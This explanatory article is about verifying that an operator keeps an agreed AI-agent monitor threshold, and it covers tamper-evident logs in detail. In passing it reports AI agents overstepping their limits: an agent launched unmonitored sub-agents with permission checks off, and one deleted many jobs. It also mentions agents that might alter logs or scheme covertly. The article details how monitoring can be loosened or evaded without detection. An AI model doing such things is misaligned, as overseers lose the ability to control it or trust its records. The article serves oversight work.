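# Verifying that an operator actually runs an externally agreed AI monitor threshold

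## What does it mean to run an agreed monitor threshold?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send messages with little or no human help. An organisation that runs many agents cannot have people watch every step, so it uses another program, called a monitor, to read each action and give it a suspicion score. An action that scores at or above a set value, called the flagging threshold, is escalated, which means it goes to a human reviewer or an automatic block.

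The operator is the organisation that runs both the agents and the monitor. It may have agreed the threshold with someone else, such as a regulator or a large customer. The verifier is the outside party that checks whether the operator keeps to the agreement. This is difficult because the threshold is a line in a configuration file on the operator's own machines, and the operator can change it in a minute without any difference being visible from outside.

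### From an action to a human decision

The monitor is often a language model. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a monitor as a model together with the prompt that instructs it. Their monitors receive a transcript of the task, which includes the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the tools' output, but not the agent's private reasoning. They then write an assessment and end with a whole number from 1 to 10.

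What happens next depends on when the monitor runs. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies monitor the agents their own staff use. The monitor reads transcripts after the fact and flags some of them, and human reviewers judge whether the flagged activity is worrying and what to do about it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that must decide before an action runs. When the monitor blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer route, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the matter goes to the user. The monitoring pipeline is everything between the action and the final decision, including any sampling or filtering.

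Harmful and harmless actions overlap in their scores, so no threshold separates them cleanly. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless work. Anthropic's figures show how large this tradeoff can be, although Anthropic added a second check instead of raising the threshold. Its fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and let through 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. After a slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

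From here on, we use an invented example in which an operator's agents take one million actions a day. The operator and the verifier have agreed on a threshold of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the pipeline flags, on a fixed reference set of harmful transcripts. The table compares the agreed threshold with an undisclosed change to 0.80. The review hours assume three minutes per flag.

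| | Threshold 0.70 (agreed) | Threshold 0.80 (loosened) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of all actions flagged | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Catch rate on the reference set | 90% | 75% |
| Review hours a day | 250 | 100 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 saves the operator 60% of the review work, but misses on the reference set rise from 10% to 25%. Suppose that 20 of the day's million actions are harmful, and that the catch rate on the reference set holds for them too. At 0.70 the monitor flags 18 of them, along with 4,982 false alarms. At 0.80 it flags 15. The lower threshold therefore gives the operator 3,000 extra flags a day to review in order to find three more harmful actions, and on most days nobody could tell which three. Storf and colleagues expect scheming, an agent's covert pursuit of goals its users do not share, to be rare, and they argue that the rate of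 false alarms therefore decides whether a monitor is usable at all.

### Why an operator might loosen the setting

An operator's most obvious motive for departing from the agreed threshold is the cost of review. Delay is another motive when the monitor must check actions before they run. Anthropic, for example, lets its agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the monitor, so that routine coding does not have to wait. Users may also want fewer interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

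An operator could also reasonably argue for fewer flags because tired people read badly. In the same post, Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. They stopped it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were approving an agent's commands as they worked, which is a different job from reviewing flags full time, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, since its automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline with volume is hard to dismiss. An operator could sincerely believe that reading 2,000 flags carefully protects people better than skimming 5,000. It may be right, but it should make that case to the verifier before changing the setting.

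An operator can also depart from the agreed threshold by accident, for example when a deployment script restores an old default or an engineer forgets to turn off a test setting. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case in which one misapplied setting disabled both blocking and logging. After an accident, any surviving records won't have been falsified, and comparing scores with flags will usually expose the problem. But an operator that loosens the threshold on purpose may alter the records to match, so a check against this has to work even when the operator knows how it works.

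### What the agreement has to fix

A verifier cannot check "threshold 0.70" on its own. The threshold applies to scores that a particular model produces, under a particular prompt, for a particular part of the traffic, and the operator can change any of these while keeping the threshold at 0.70. A testable version of the example agreement might specify the following.

| Term | In the example |
|---|---|
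| Monitor | One model version and one prompt, each fixed by a commitment (a short cryptographic value that pins down a file without revealing it) |
| Score scale | 0 to 1; a missing or unreadable score counts as 1 |
| Traffic | All agent actions, without exemptions |
| Threshold | The operator flags every action that scores 0.70 or more |
| Later filters | None; every flag reaches a human reviewer |
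| Review deadline | 24 hours |
| Changes | Verifier's consent beforehand; emergency changes reported within a day |

The agreement should first specify the monitor's version, because scores do not carry over from one model to the next. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three language models score the same research proposals with the same prompt. One model became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Another, Mistral-Small, gave 93% of the proposals the same score after its update, though it still wrote a sensible, specific assessment of each. These models were judging research proposals, not agents, but the mechanism is the same. A threshold above that score would flag almost nothing, while one at or below it would flag almost everything. The agreement should also specify the prompt's exact wording. When Zhang and Yang rephrased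 the prompt without changing its meaning, the updated Mistral-Small's scores partly spread out again, while its predecessor's stayed as they were. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), the threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold across six candidate models for deciding when an assistant should step in.

If the monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal states of the agent's own model, the agreement must also name the agent's version. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze a probe and its threshold, then replaced the underlying language model with an ordinary public update. In one of 18 comparisons, the catch rate on harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. In another, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones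 about as well as before, so every update would have passed a test that measured only ranking.

The monitor's prompt defines the score scale. The prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means complete uncertainty about whether anything is wrong, while Storf and colleagues use 1 to 10. Without these definitions, 0.70 could mean strong suspicion or mild doubt. A smaller issue is how to treat a reply that contains no usable score. Storf and colleagues record a 5 when the monitor refuses or garbles its answer. This is harmless in a research comparison, but under a threshold of 7 it would let through every action that the monitor failed to judge.

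Coverage, the share of actions that reach the monitor, can matter more than the threshold. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), which summarises a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, one monitor covered 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. If the operator in the example scored a random quarter of its actions, the catch rate over all traffic would be at most 22.5%, even with the threshold still at 0.70.

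The kind of traffic matters as well as the amount, especially when the agreement includes a false-positive budget, a cap on the harmless actions that the monitor may flag. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several malicious-prompt detectors so that each would flag 5% of curated prompts. On prompts from real users, one of these detectors flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was attached to. An operator facing that many flags would be under pressure to raise the threshold immediately, partly because of the original budget.

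The agreement needs a separate term for the filters that come after the monitor, because a flag is worth little if nobody sees it. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. These filters can be strict. According to ai.rud.is, about 50 transcripts a week reach manual review at the end of Anthropic's pipeline. The agreement also needs a deadline for review, because without one, a flag opened three weeks late would still count as reviewed. GovAI asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection.

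The last term covers changes, and it should not be so strict that the operator avoids improving the monitor. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests a suitable measure, the share of requests in a standing set on which the old and new versions produce different outcomes. A difference doesn't prove that the monitor has been loosened, since the new version may be better, but the verifier then knows which cases to read before consenting.

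### Fixing a number or fixing a result

Because the threshold depends on so much else, the parties might instead agree that the pipeline must catch at least 90% of the reference set while flagging no more than 0.5% of ordinary traffic. The operator could then adjust the threshold when the monitor changes. Suppose a new monitor catches 90% at a threshold of 0.62. If the parties had agreed only on a threshold of 0.70, the operator would have to keep a setting that now catches less, and a verifier who saw 0.62 in the file could not tell whether the monitoring had become stricter or merely different.

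But a result is hard to measure precisely from a small sample. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from 52 cases, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In the running example, the miss rate is 10% at the agreed threshold and 25% at the loosened one. Both fall inside that range, so a reference set of 52 transcripts could easily fail to distinguish the two settings, while several hundred would be enough.

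It also matters who holds the test set, because an operator that has it can tune the monitor to reach 90% on that set without doing as well on other attacks. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its monitor, and strengthened the monitor against the attacks that Apollo shared. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic never saw. The strengthened monitor caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. A test on the shared attacks could not have shown that the improvement was general, because Anthropic had strengthened the monitor against them.

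The more serious weakness is that a test on a reference set measures the pipeline only during the test, so it cannot show which threshold the operator applied to yesterday's traffic. A verifier can check the agreed number against each record. If an action scored 0.74 and was not flagged, that record is evidence of a breach without any statistical argument. A better agreement therefore uses both the test result and the number. The parties use the result to set the number at which a given monitor version must run, and the verifier checks for that number in daily operation. When the version changes, the parties repeat the test and record a new number.

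### How many records to check

Whether the verifier reads entries in a tamper-evident log, has the monitor rerun on stored actions or slips harmless imitations of harmful ones into the traffic, it will see only a sample. One rule governs all such sampling. If a fraction f of the records is faulty and the verifier checks k of them at random, each check misses the fault with probability 1 − f, and all k miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one faulty record is therefore

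1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a fraction f of the records are faulty, a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record takes about 3/f checks. That is 299 checks for f = 1%, and about 3,000 if one record in a thousand is faulty. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The result does depend on the operator being unable to predict which records will be checked, so the verifier should draw the sample after the operator has fixed the records. It also depends on each check detecting any fault in the record.

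A verifier needs far fewer checks if it samples only the records that the agreed rule says should be flagged. With a million actions a day, a 1% allowance for faulty records is generous, because it comes to 10,000 actions, twice the number of flags that the agreement produces. In the running example, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 affects the 3,000 actions a day that score between the two, or 0.3% of all records. A verifier that samples from the whole million needs 998 checks for a 95% chance of finding one of them. If it samples only from the 5,000 records with scores of 0.70 or more, three in five are faulty, and four checks are enough. This works only if the recorded scores are the real ones. If the operator writes 0.69 where the monitor gave 0.75, the faulty record is no longer in that group, and the verifier won't find it there.

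## How can monitoring be loosened while the stated threshold stays the same?

An operator can keep the threshold at 0.70 and still loosen monitoring by changing something earlier in the pipeline, such as which actions reach the monitor, or something later, such as how many flags reviewers read. Many of these changes are ordinary engineering decisions, so operators also loosen monitoring by accident.

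The table shows some of them in the running example. Each one cuts the number of flags that people read from 5,000 to 2,000 a day, just as raising the threshold to 0.80 would. As before, 20 of the day's million actions are harmful. Changes that don't depend on the scores are assumed to drop harmful and harmless actions at the same rate.

| What changes | Harmful actions a person sees, out of 20 |
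|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| The operator raises the threshold to 0.80 | 15 |
| The operator scores a random 40% of actions | 7 |
| The operator lowers every score by 0.10 | 15 |
| A later filter drops 60% of flags at random | 7 |
| A cap admits 2,000 flags a day, highest scores first | 15 |
| A cap admits 2,000 flags a day, earliest first | 7 |
| Reviewers close 3,000 flags unread, at random | 7 |

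Changes that keep the highest-scoring actions under review drop three harmful actions a day from review, while changes that ignore the scores drop eleven. An operator that wants to save review time would therefore often miss fewer harmful actions by openly raising the threshold than by keeping it the same and cutting review in other ways.

### Traffic that never reaches the monitor

Operators usually exempt a particular kind of traffic rather than a random sample, because it produces many false alarms, because checks would slow it down or because it seems safe. Suppose that the agents that maintain the operator's servers take a tenth of all actions in the example but half of the harmful ones, because they have the widest access. If the operator exempts them, coverage falls only to 90%, but the monitor catches nine harmful actions a day instead of 18. If an agreement sets a single coverage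 figure for all traffic, checking that figure would not show that the number of harmful actions caught had halved.

An exemption can also rest on a wrong idea of what is dangerous. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents leaves out steps in which the agent uses no tool, on the theory that such steps can't do harm. The post objects that an agent could use those steps to plan, or to persuade the user of something.

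An exemption from monitoring can also spread to agents started by an exempt agent. ai.rud.is describes an incident involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and these were not monitored either. Staff noticed only when one of these new agents deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a monitoring record. The company has since extended monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

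### A different monitor, or different scores

An operator can also replace or retrain the monitor. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a well-argued, publicly disclosed case. The company redrew the line between allowed and blocked biology content with expert advice, then retrained its classifier to match. It checked that the new classifier still generally responded to harmful and dual-use research content, and reported that the classifier would block far fewer harmless requests. An operator that retrained its monitor without telling the verifier could move the line much further while keeping the agreed threshold the same.

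An operator can loosen monitoring without replacing the monitor by rescaling its scores. Suppose the operator's software subtracts 0.10 from each score before comparing it with the stated threshold of 0.70. The software then flags an action only if the monitor's original score is at least 0.80. More generally, if the software applies any steadily increasing function g to the scores, the threshold on the original scale becomes the score s for which g(s) = 0.70. Multiplying every score by 0.875 also moves the threshold to 0.80, and squaring every score moves it to about 0.84. None of these functions changes the order of the scores, so a test of ranking alone would not detect them.

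This can easily happen by accident. Suppose the monitor answers with a whole number from 1 to 10, and the software converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. If the software divides by 10, a 7 becomes 0.70 and the pipeline flags the action. An engineer might later notice that this conversion never produces a zero and replace it with (score − 1)/9. A 7 now becomes 0.67, and the pipeline flags only an 8 or higher. Both conversions are reasonable, and the engineer may not realise that the second one loosens the monitoring.

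Changing how several scores are combined has a similar effect. If the operator runs the monitor twice on each action and takes the higher score, an action that scores 0.75 and 0.60 produces a flag. Switching to the average, 0.675, removes that flag.

### Flags that nobody reads

After the threshold comparison, a filter may remove flags that look like false alarms. Nearly all of the flags in the example are false alarms, so a perfect filter could eliminate almost all of the review work without dropping a true case. Real filters make mistakes. According to thezvi, the second stage of Anthropic's pipeline lost most of the true cases in two of its tests. A filter may also drop repeat flags from an agent that reviewers have recently cleared. This saves reviewers from reading the same harmless pattern repeatedly, but an agent cleared after one harmless flag in the morning can then go unwatched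 for the rest of the day.

A cap on the number of flags makes the effective threshold depend on the volume of traffic. If the pipeline admits the 2,000 highest-scoring actions out of a million a day, it admits 0.2% of them, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.80 in the example. If traffic doubles and the mix of actions stays the same, 4,000 actions a day score 0.80 or more, and the cap excludes half of them. Monitoring has then become looser, although nobody has changed a setting. A cap also excludes more suspicious actions on days when there are more of them. If one malfunctioning agent produces 1,500 very high scores in a day, these fill three quarters of the places and displace suspicious actions by other agents.

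The operator can also loosen monitoring at the last stage, human review. If it pays for only 100 of the 250 hours that a day's flags require, reviewers must either spend 72 seconds on each flag instead of three minutes or close 3,000 flags unread. Closing the 3,000 with the lowest scores has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.80. The records may still show that a person handled every flag within the agreed 24 hours.

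### Anthropic's human-feedback traffic

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed a long-running fault of the first kind, in which traffic never reached the monitor. The company uses classifiers to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon, and it first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

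Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and the great majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer, who attacks models to find their weaknesses.

This happened because the requests carried a marker that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The marker switched off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have caught. That left no list of suspicious exchanges to review, so Anthropic later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

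These classifiers differ from the monitor in the running example because they block answers to people instead of flagging agents' actions, and Anthropic had not agreed their settings with an outside party. But the same fault could occur in an agent monitor, and a verifier would have learned nothing from the classifiers' threshold about traffic they never scored. A much simpler check, comparing the number of exchanges the platforms carried with the number the classifiers scored, would have exposed the gap, since the platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day on average and the classifiers scored none of them.

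For its retrospective review, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful ends. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

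The result is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic names red-teaming as a job through which a malicious person could have gained access, and that person's questions would have looked like part of the work. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378, and four of the 378 were misuse, there was only about a 28% chance that the sample included at least one of the four. Even then, a reviewer might have mistaken it for an ordinary exercise.

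An outside party could have learned little from totals. The 1,197 high-risk transcripts over eleven months come to fewer than four a day. The original classifiers may well have flagged more often than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but if they had flagged at a similar rate, a verifier who watched only the company's total number of flags would hardly have noticed that these flags were missing.

The gap also affected a published safety rating. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and the report did not treat the human-feedback platforms as a place where misuse could occur. Anthropic has since corrected the February rating from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, this change was in the category of known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also writes that the discovery makes it more likely that there are other gaps of this kind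 it doesn't know about.

Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports how Anthropic found the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outside tip led the company to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use several models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

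### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

Banks have run monitors with thresholds for much longer than AI companies have, and one American case shows what happens when an organisation loosens its monitoring on purpose. The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The case involved U.S. Bank, the main subsidiary of U.S. Bancorp and then the country's fifth-largest bank, whose main regulator was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The bank set its own thresholds without agreeing them with the OCC, but the law required it to fit its monitoring to its risks.

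The fullest account is a Justice Department statement of facts that U.S. Bancorp accepted as accurate. From 2004 the bank used a program called SearchSpace, part of which scored every transaction each month by how unusual it was for that customer. The bank had the program produce a fixed number of alerts, as the vendor had recommended, instead of investigating every transaction above a certain score. The bank lowered that number from as many as 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew.

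The bank said it made the reductions because a second part of the program, a set of rules called queries, found suspicious activity more often. But it had only 22 queries, and it capped alerts from the six that produced the most. The bank acknowledged in internal documents as early as 2005 that the limits depended increasingly on staffing. In 2012, it had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators.

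U.S. Bank also loosened its monitoring at other stages. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes a rule that stopped a query from producing a new alert on any account with an alert in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 worthwhile alerts. In June 2013 the bank's monitoring of wire transfers produced alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some possibly duplicates, but investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

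Some transactions never reached the program. From 2009 people could send money through Western Union at the bank's branches without having an account there, and SearchSpace did not cover these transfers. The bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions worth $582 million in 2012, about half of them for people who weren't its customers. It regarded the service as one of its riskiest products. Branch employees reported possible money laundering in these transactions, but the department responsible did not begin investigating their reports until June 2013.

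A new anti-money-laundering officer, who joined the bank in July 2012, ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts from the scoring program. In February 2013 the bank set fixed score thresholds instead, but it chose them to reproduce the old limit of 500 alerts, and the program went on producing between 380 and 610 a month. The bank could then have truthfully said that this part of its monitoring had fixed thresholds and no cap. An outsider would have had to ask how the bank chose the thresholds to learn that they were set to match the old limit.

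During the OCC's reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave it documents with monthly alert targets and some test results. But bank officials did not disclose that the bank set its alert limits by staffing, even when the OCC asked how it managed alerts. The chief compliance officer later told his successors that the OCC knew about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it, and he removed the alert caps from a presentation they had prepared for the chief executive. The OCC had also asked for an independent assessment of SearchSpace, but the employee who managed the program wrote it himself and had a colleague sign it, assuring the colleague that he was not vouching for anything.

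The practice came to light in early 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had previously worked at the bank found signs of the limits and began to ask questions. The bank later reanalysed the transactions from the six months before each repair, which produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. In February 2018 U.S. Bancorp agreed to forfeit $528 million in a settlement with the Justice Department, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Other agencies imposed partly overlapping penalties, and Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) puts the total at $613 million.

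### What below-threshold testing shows

U.S. Bank had known for years from its own tests that its limits were too strict. In below-threshold testing, investigators take a sample of cases that fall just short of an alert and examine them as if the system had flagged them. The threshold is probably low enough if hardly any turn out to be suspicious, but if many do, the organisation is missing cases it should investigate.

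By October 2009 the bank had tested 47 cases that fell less than 10% outside the alert threshold, and 17 of them led to a report to FinCEN. The officer in charge put the reporting rate at 26% in a memo, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. The sample was small, but the true rate was probably between a quarter and a half. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests told the same officer that the rate over the past year had been between 30% and 80% for the four queries he tested. FinCEN gives the average as 50%.

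Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to lower the thresholds but lacked the investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers the tests identified would eventually cross the threshold anyway. According to the Justice Department, fewer than half of the customers in the small sample behind this claim did so, and the stated reason didn't account for the delay for those who did. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason, that the bank was doing nothing about the high rates, partly because he knew the OCC could ask for the minutes.

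The tests are most informative about cases near the threshold. When the bank later reanalysed its past transactions, only about 9% of the additional alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the tests. The comparison is not exact, because the reanalysis also covered Western Union transfers and expanded queries. Still, it suggests that the rate just below a threshold may not hold for everything the system missed.

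The method is also harder to apply to AI agents when few actions near the threshold are harmful. In the running example, only three of the 3,000 actions a day that score between 0.70 and 0.80 are harmful. If the operator had loosened the threshold to 0.80 and a reviewer then read 100 of these actions, the chance of finding a harmful one would be about 10%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 1,900, which would take 95 hours. The bank got clear results from a few dozen cases because suspicious transactions were common near its thresholds and a report requires only suspicion. An operator of AI agents could likewise count the actions that a careful reviewer would want to investigate further, instead of only those that prove harmful.

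Such a test can also help detect rescaled scores. When the parties agree on the threshold, reviewers can read a sample of actions that score between 0.60 and 0.70 and record how many deserve further investigation. If the operator later lowers every score by 0.10, that range will contain actions that would previously have scored between 0.70 and 0.80, and the share that deserves investigation should rise. A change in the agents' work could have the same effect, so a higher share would justify a closer look but would not prove a breach. This works only if the operator cannot end the tests on its own, as U.S. Bank did.

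### An unnoticed fault and a deliberate choice

Anthropic's gap was a fault that went unnoticed for eleven months, while U.S. Bank chose its caps deliberately and several officials knew about them for years. The stated setting would not have revealed either problem, because Anthropic's classifiers never processed the affected traffic and the bank had picked its score threshold to keep the old cap in place.

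Both organisations also lost evidence that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic's marker turned off logging as well as blocking, and U.S. Bank cancelled the tests that showed what it was missing. A verifier should therefore treat a missing record or a cancelled test as a breach in itself, without first having to establish whether the operator intended it. Similarly, under the civil rules that FinCEN applied to U.S. Bank, the government can show that a bank broke the rules "willfully" by proving reckless disregard or deliberate blindness, even if it can't prove that anyone knew of the violation.

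## What can tamper-evident logs of scores and escalations prove?

A verifier can treat a missing or altered record as a breach only if it can detect the deletion or change. Anyone who administers the operator's machines can edit an ordinary log stored on them. With a tamper-evident log, the operator still keeps the file but regularly gives outsiders a short value computed from all the records so far. If the operator later changes or deletes one of those records, the log no longer matches that value.

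### What one record contains

In the running example, the monitoring software writes a record for each of the day's million actions. The record for a flagged action might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 481,207 |
| Action | Commitment to the agent's tool call and the transcript before it |
| Monitor | Commitment to the model version and prompt |
| Score | 0.74 |
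| Threshold applied | 0.70 |
| Decision | Flagged |
| Time | 11:33 |

The operator commits to each action by logging a hash of it rather than the action itself. A hash is a short value that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The common function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the operator later shows the action to the verifier, the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the record. The operator should hash the action together with a long random number and store that number with the action. Otherwise anyone with the log could guess a short command and check the guess by hashing it.

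The agreement fixes the threshold, but the record should still include the value the software applied. Then, if an action that scored 0.74 has no flag, the verifier can see whether a raised threshold was the reason.

A reviewer reaches the flag hours later, when nobody may change the first record, so the operator adds a second one. It refers to record number 481,207 and gives the reviewer's code, the times the reviewer opened and closed the flag, and the outcome. If the monitor reads transcripts after the actions have happened, the operator also has to log each score in a separate record. The verifier can then also check that every action has a score.

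### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest way to tie the records together is a hash chain. The software hashes the first record, then hashes the result together with the second record, and so on. In the notation of Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, the value after record i is

C_i = H(C_(i−1) ‖ X_i),

where X_i is the record, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A change to any record changes every later value in the chain. The operator could still alter record 3 and quickly recompute everything after it, so the chain protects nothing until someone else holds one of its values.

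Hash chains are also slow to check. To prove that one record belongs to a chain, the operator must account for every record between it and the value the verifier holds. Crosby and Wallach calculate that this takes 40 million hashes on average in a log of 80 million events. Their structure, a version of the Merkle tree, needs about 3 kilobytes of data for the same proof.

A Merkle tree joins hashes in pairs instead of in a line. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for exposing wrongly issued website certificates, uses essentially the same tree (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013, *Certificate Transparency*). A tree with seven records looks like this, where h3 is the hash of record 3 and h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together.

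```
                  root
               /        \
          h1234          h567
         /     \        /    \
      h12      h34    h56     h7
     /  \     /  \    /  \
    h1  h2   h3  h4  h5  h6
```

Suppose the verifier holds the root, and the operator wants to prove that record 4, with its score of 0.74, is in the log. The operator sends record 4 and the hashes h3, h12 and h567. The verifier then does the following.

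1. It hashes record 4 to get h4.
2. It hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34.
3. It hashes h12 and h34 together to get h1234.
4. It hashes h1234 and h567 together and compares the result with the root.

This is an inclusion proof. If the operator had since changed the score to 0.64, step 1 would give a different h4 and step 4 a different root. To hide the change, the operator would have to find other values that still led to the old root, which would require breaking the hash function. The verifier learns nothing about the other six records.

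A consistency proof shows that the operator has only appended records to a log. Suppose the verifier received a root, the hash of h12 and h3, when the log had three records. The log now has seven records and a new root, and the operator sends h3, h4, h12 and h567. The verifier recomputes the old root from h12 and h3, then computes h34, h1234 and the new root. If both results match the roots it received, the first three records are the same in both versions of the log.

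Each added level doubles the number of records that a tree can hold, so a million records need 20 levels. An inclusion proof contains one 32-byte hash for each level, which comes to 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes, according to the limit given by Laurie and colleagues. After a year the example log would hold 365 million records, and an inclusion proof would take only 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. Speed is not an obstacle either, since Crosby and Wallach logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009 and the example needs about 12.

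### How often the operator must commit

The operator signs the root together with the number of records and the time, and sends the result, called a signed tree head, to the verifier. The verifier keeps every tree head and, when a new one arrives, asks for a consistency proof between it and the previous one. The signature prevents the operator from later denying that it sent that root.

The operator can still rewrite the newest records until the next tree head is published. Hoang, Wu and Yuan describe the same weakness in ordinary computer logs in *Faster Yet Safer*, where a record becomes tamper-proof only some time after the event. This delay grows with the load, so an intruder who triggers a burst of events may have time to take over the machine and alter the records of the break-in. An AI agent with broad access to the operator's servers could do the same, so the operator has its own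 reason to want short intervals between tree heads.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft proposal for private logs of this kind, would require the operator to declare a maximum interval between tree heads, so that a missing one can be detected. If the operator in the example sends one every ten minutes, about 7,000 records are open to change at any time.

A short interval stops the operator from changing the record with hindsight. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database at noon, and the monitor scored the action at 0.74 but the pipeline did not flag it. The score is fixed by 12:10, so the operator cannot lower it to 0.64 when the customer complains that evening. But if the operator's software had written 0.64 in the first place, the log would preserve that false score too.

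### Different logs for different parties

An operator cannot show two histories to a single verifier that keeps every tree head. But several parties may rely on the log, such as a regulator and two large customers. The operator could keep two logs under the same name, one omitting an embarrassing incident, and show each party only one. Each log would grow consistently, and every proof would pass.

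A log can show different views to different clients. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues expected users to catch this by gossip, exchanging tree heads with one another, but left the method for another document. Two conflicting tree heads signed by the same log prove misconduct. In the successor standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling concede that a log can get around the checks this way, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

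Gossip is hard to arrange among millions of web browsers, but a regulator and two customers could compare tree heads in one short message a day. But they would have to know of one another, and a court or a new customer might want to rely on the log years later. Outside witnesses solve this. A witness receives each tree head, checks that it extends the last one it accepted from that log, and adds its own signature. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, the signature means that, at the stated time, the largest consistent tree head the witness had seen for this log had this root. Another version of the log could still exist that the witness has not seen.

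For this reason a verifier should ask for signatures from several witnesses. If the parties name five witnesses and require three to sign each tree head, any two groups of signers share at least one member. The operator could then get two conflicting tree heads accepted only if a witness signed both. If the parties require four signatures, any two groups share at least three members, and the operator would need three dishonest witnesses. This protection fails if each party chooses its own witnesses, because two separate groups might never compare what they saw.

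Witnesses need few resources because they handle only tree heads and short proofs, never the records. Mih adds that the operator may not count a witness it runs itself. Mih also notes that a witness that only timestamps a tree head, without comparing it with the last one it accepted, shows that the tree head existed but does not rule out a second version of the log.

### Checking the threshold against the records

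Once the records are fixed, the main check is simple. For every record i with a score of at least 0.70, there must be a review record j that refers to it, and

time of j − time of i ≤ 24 hours.

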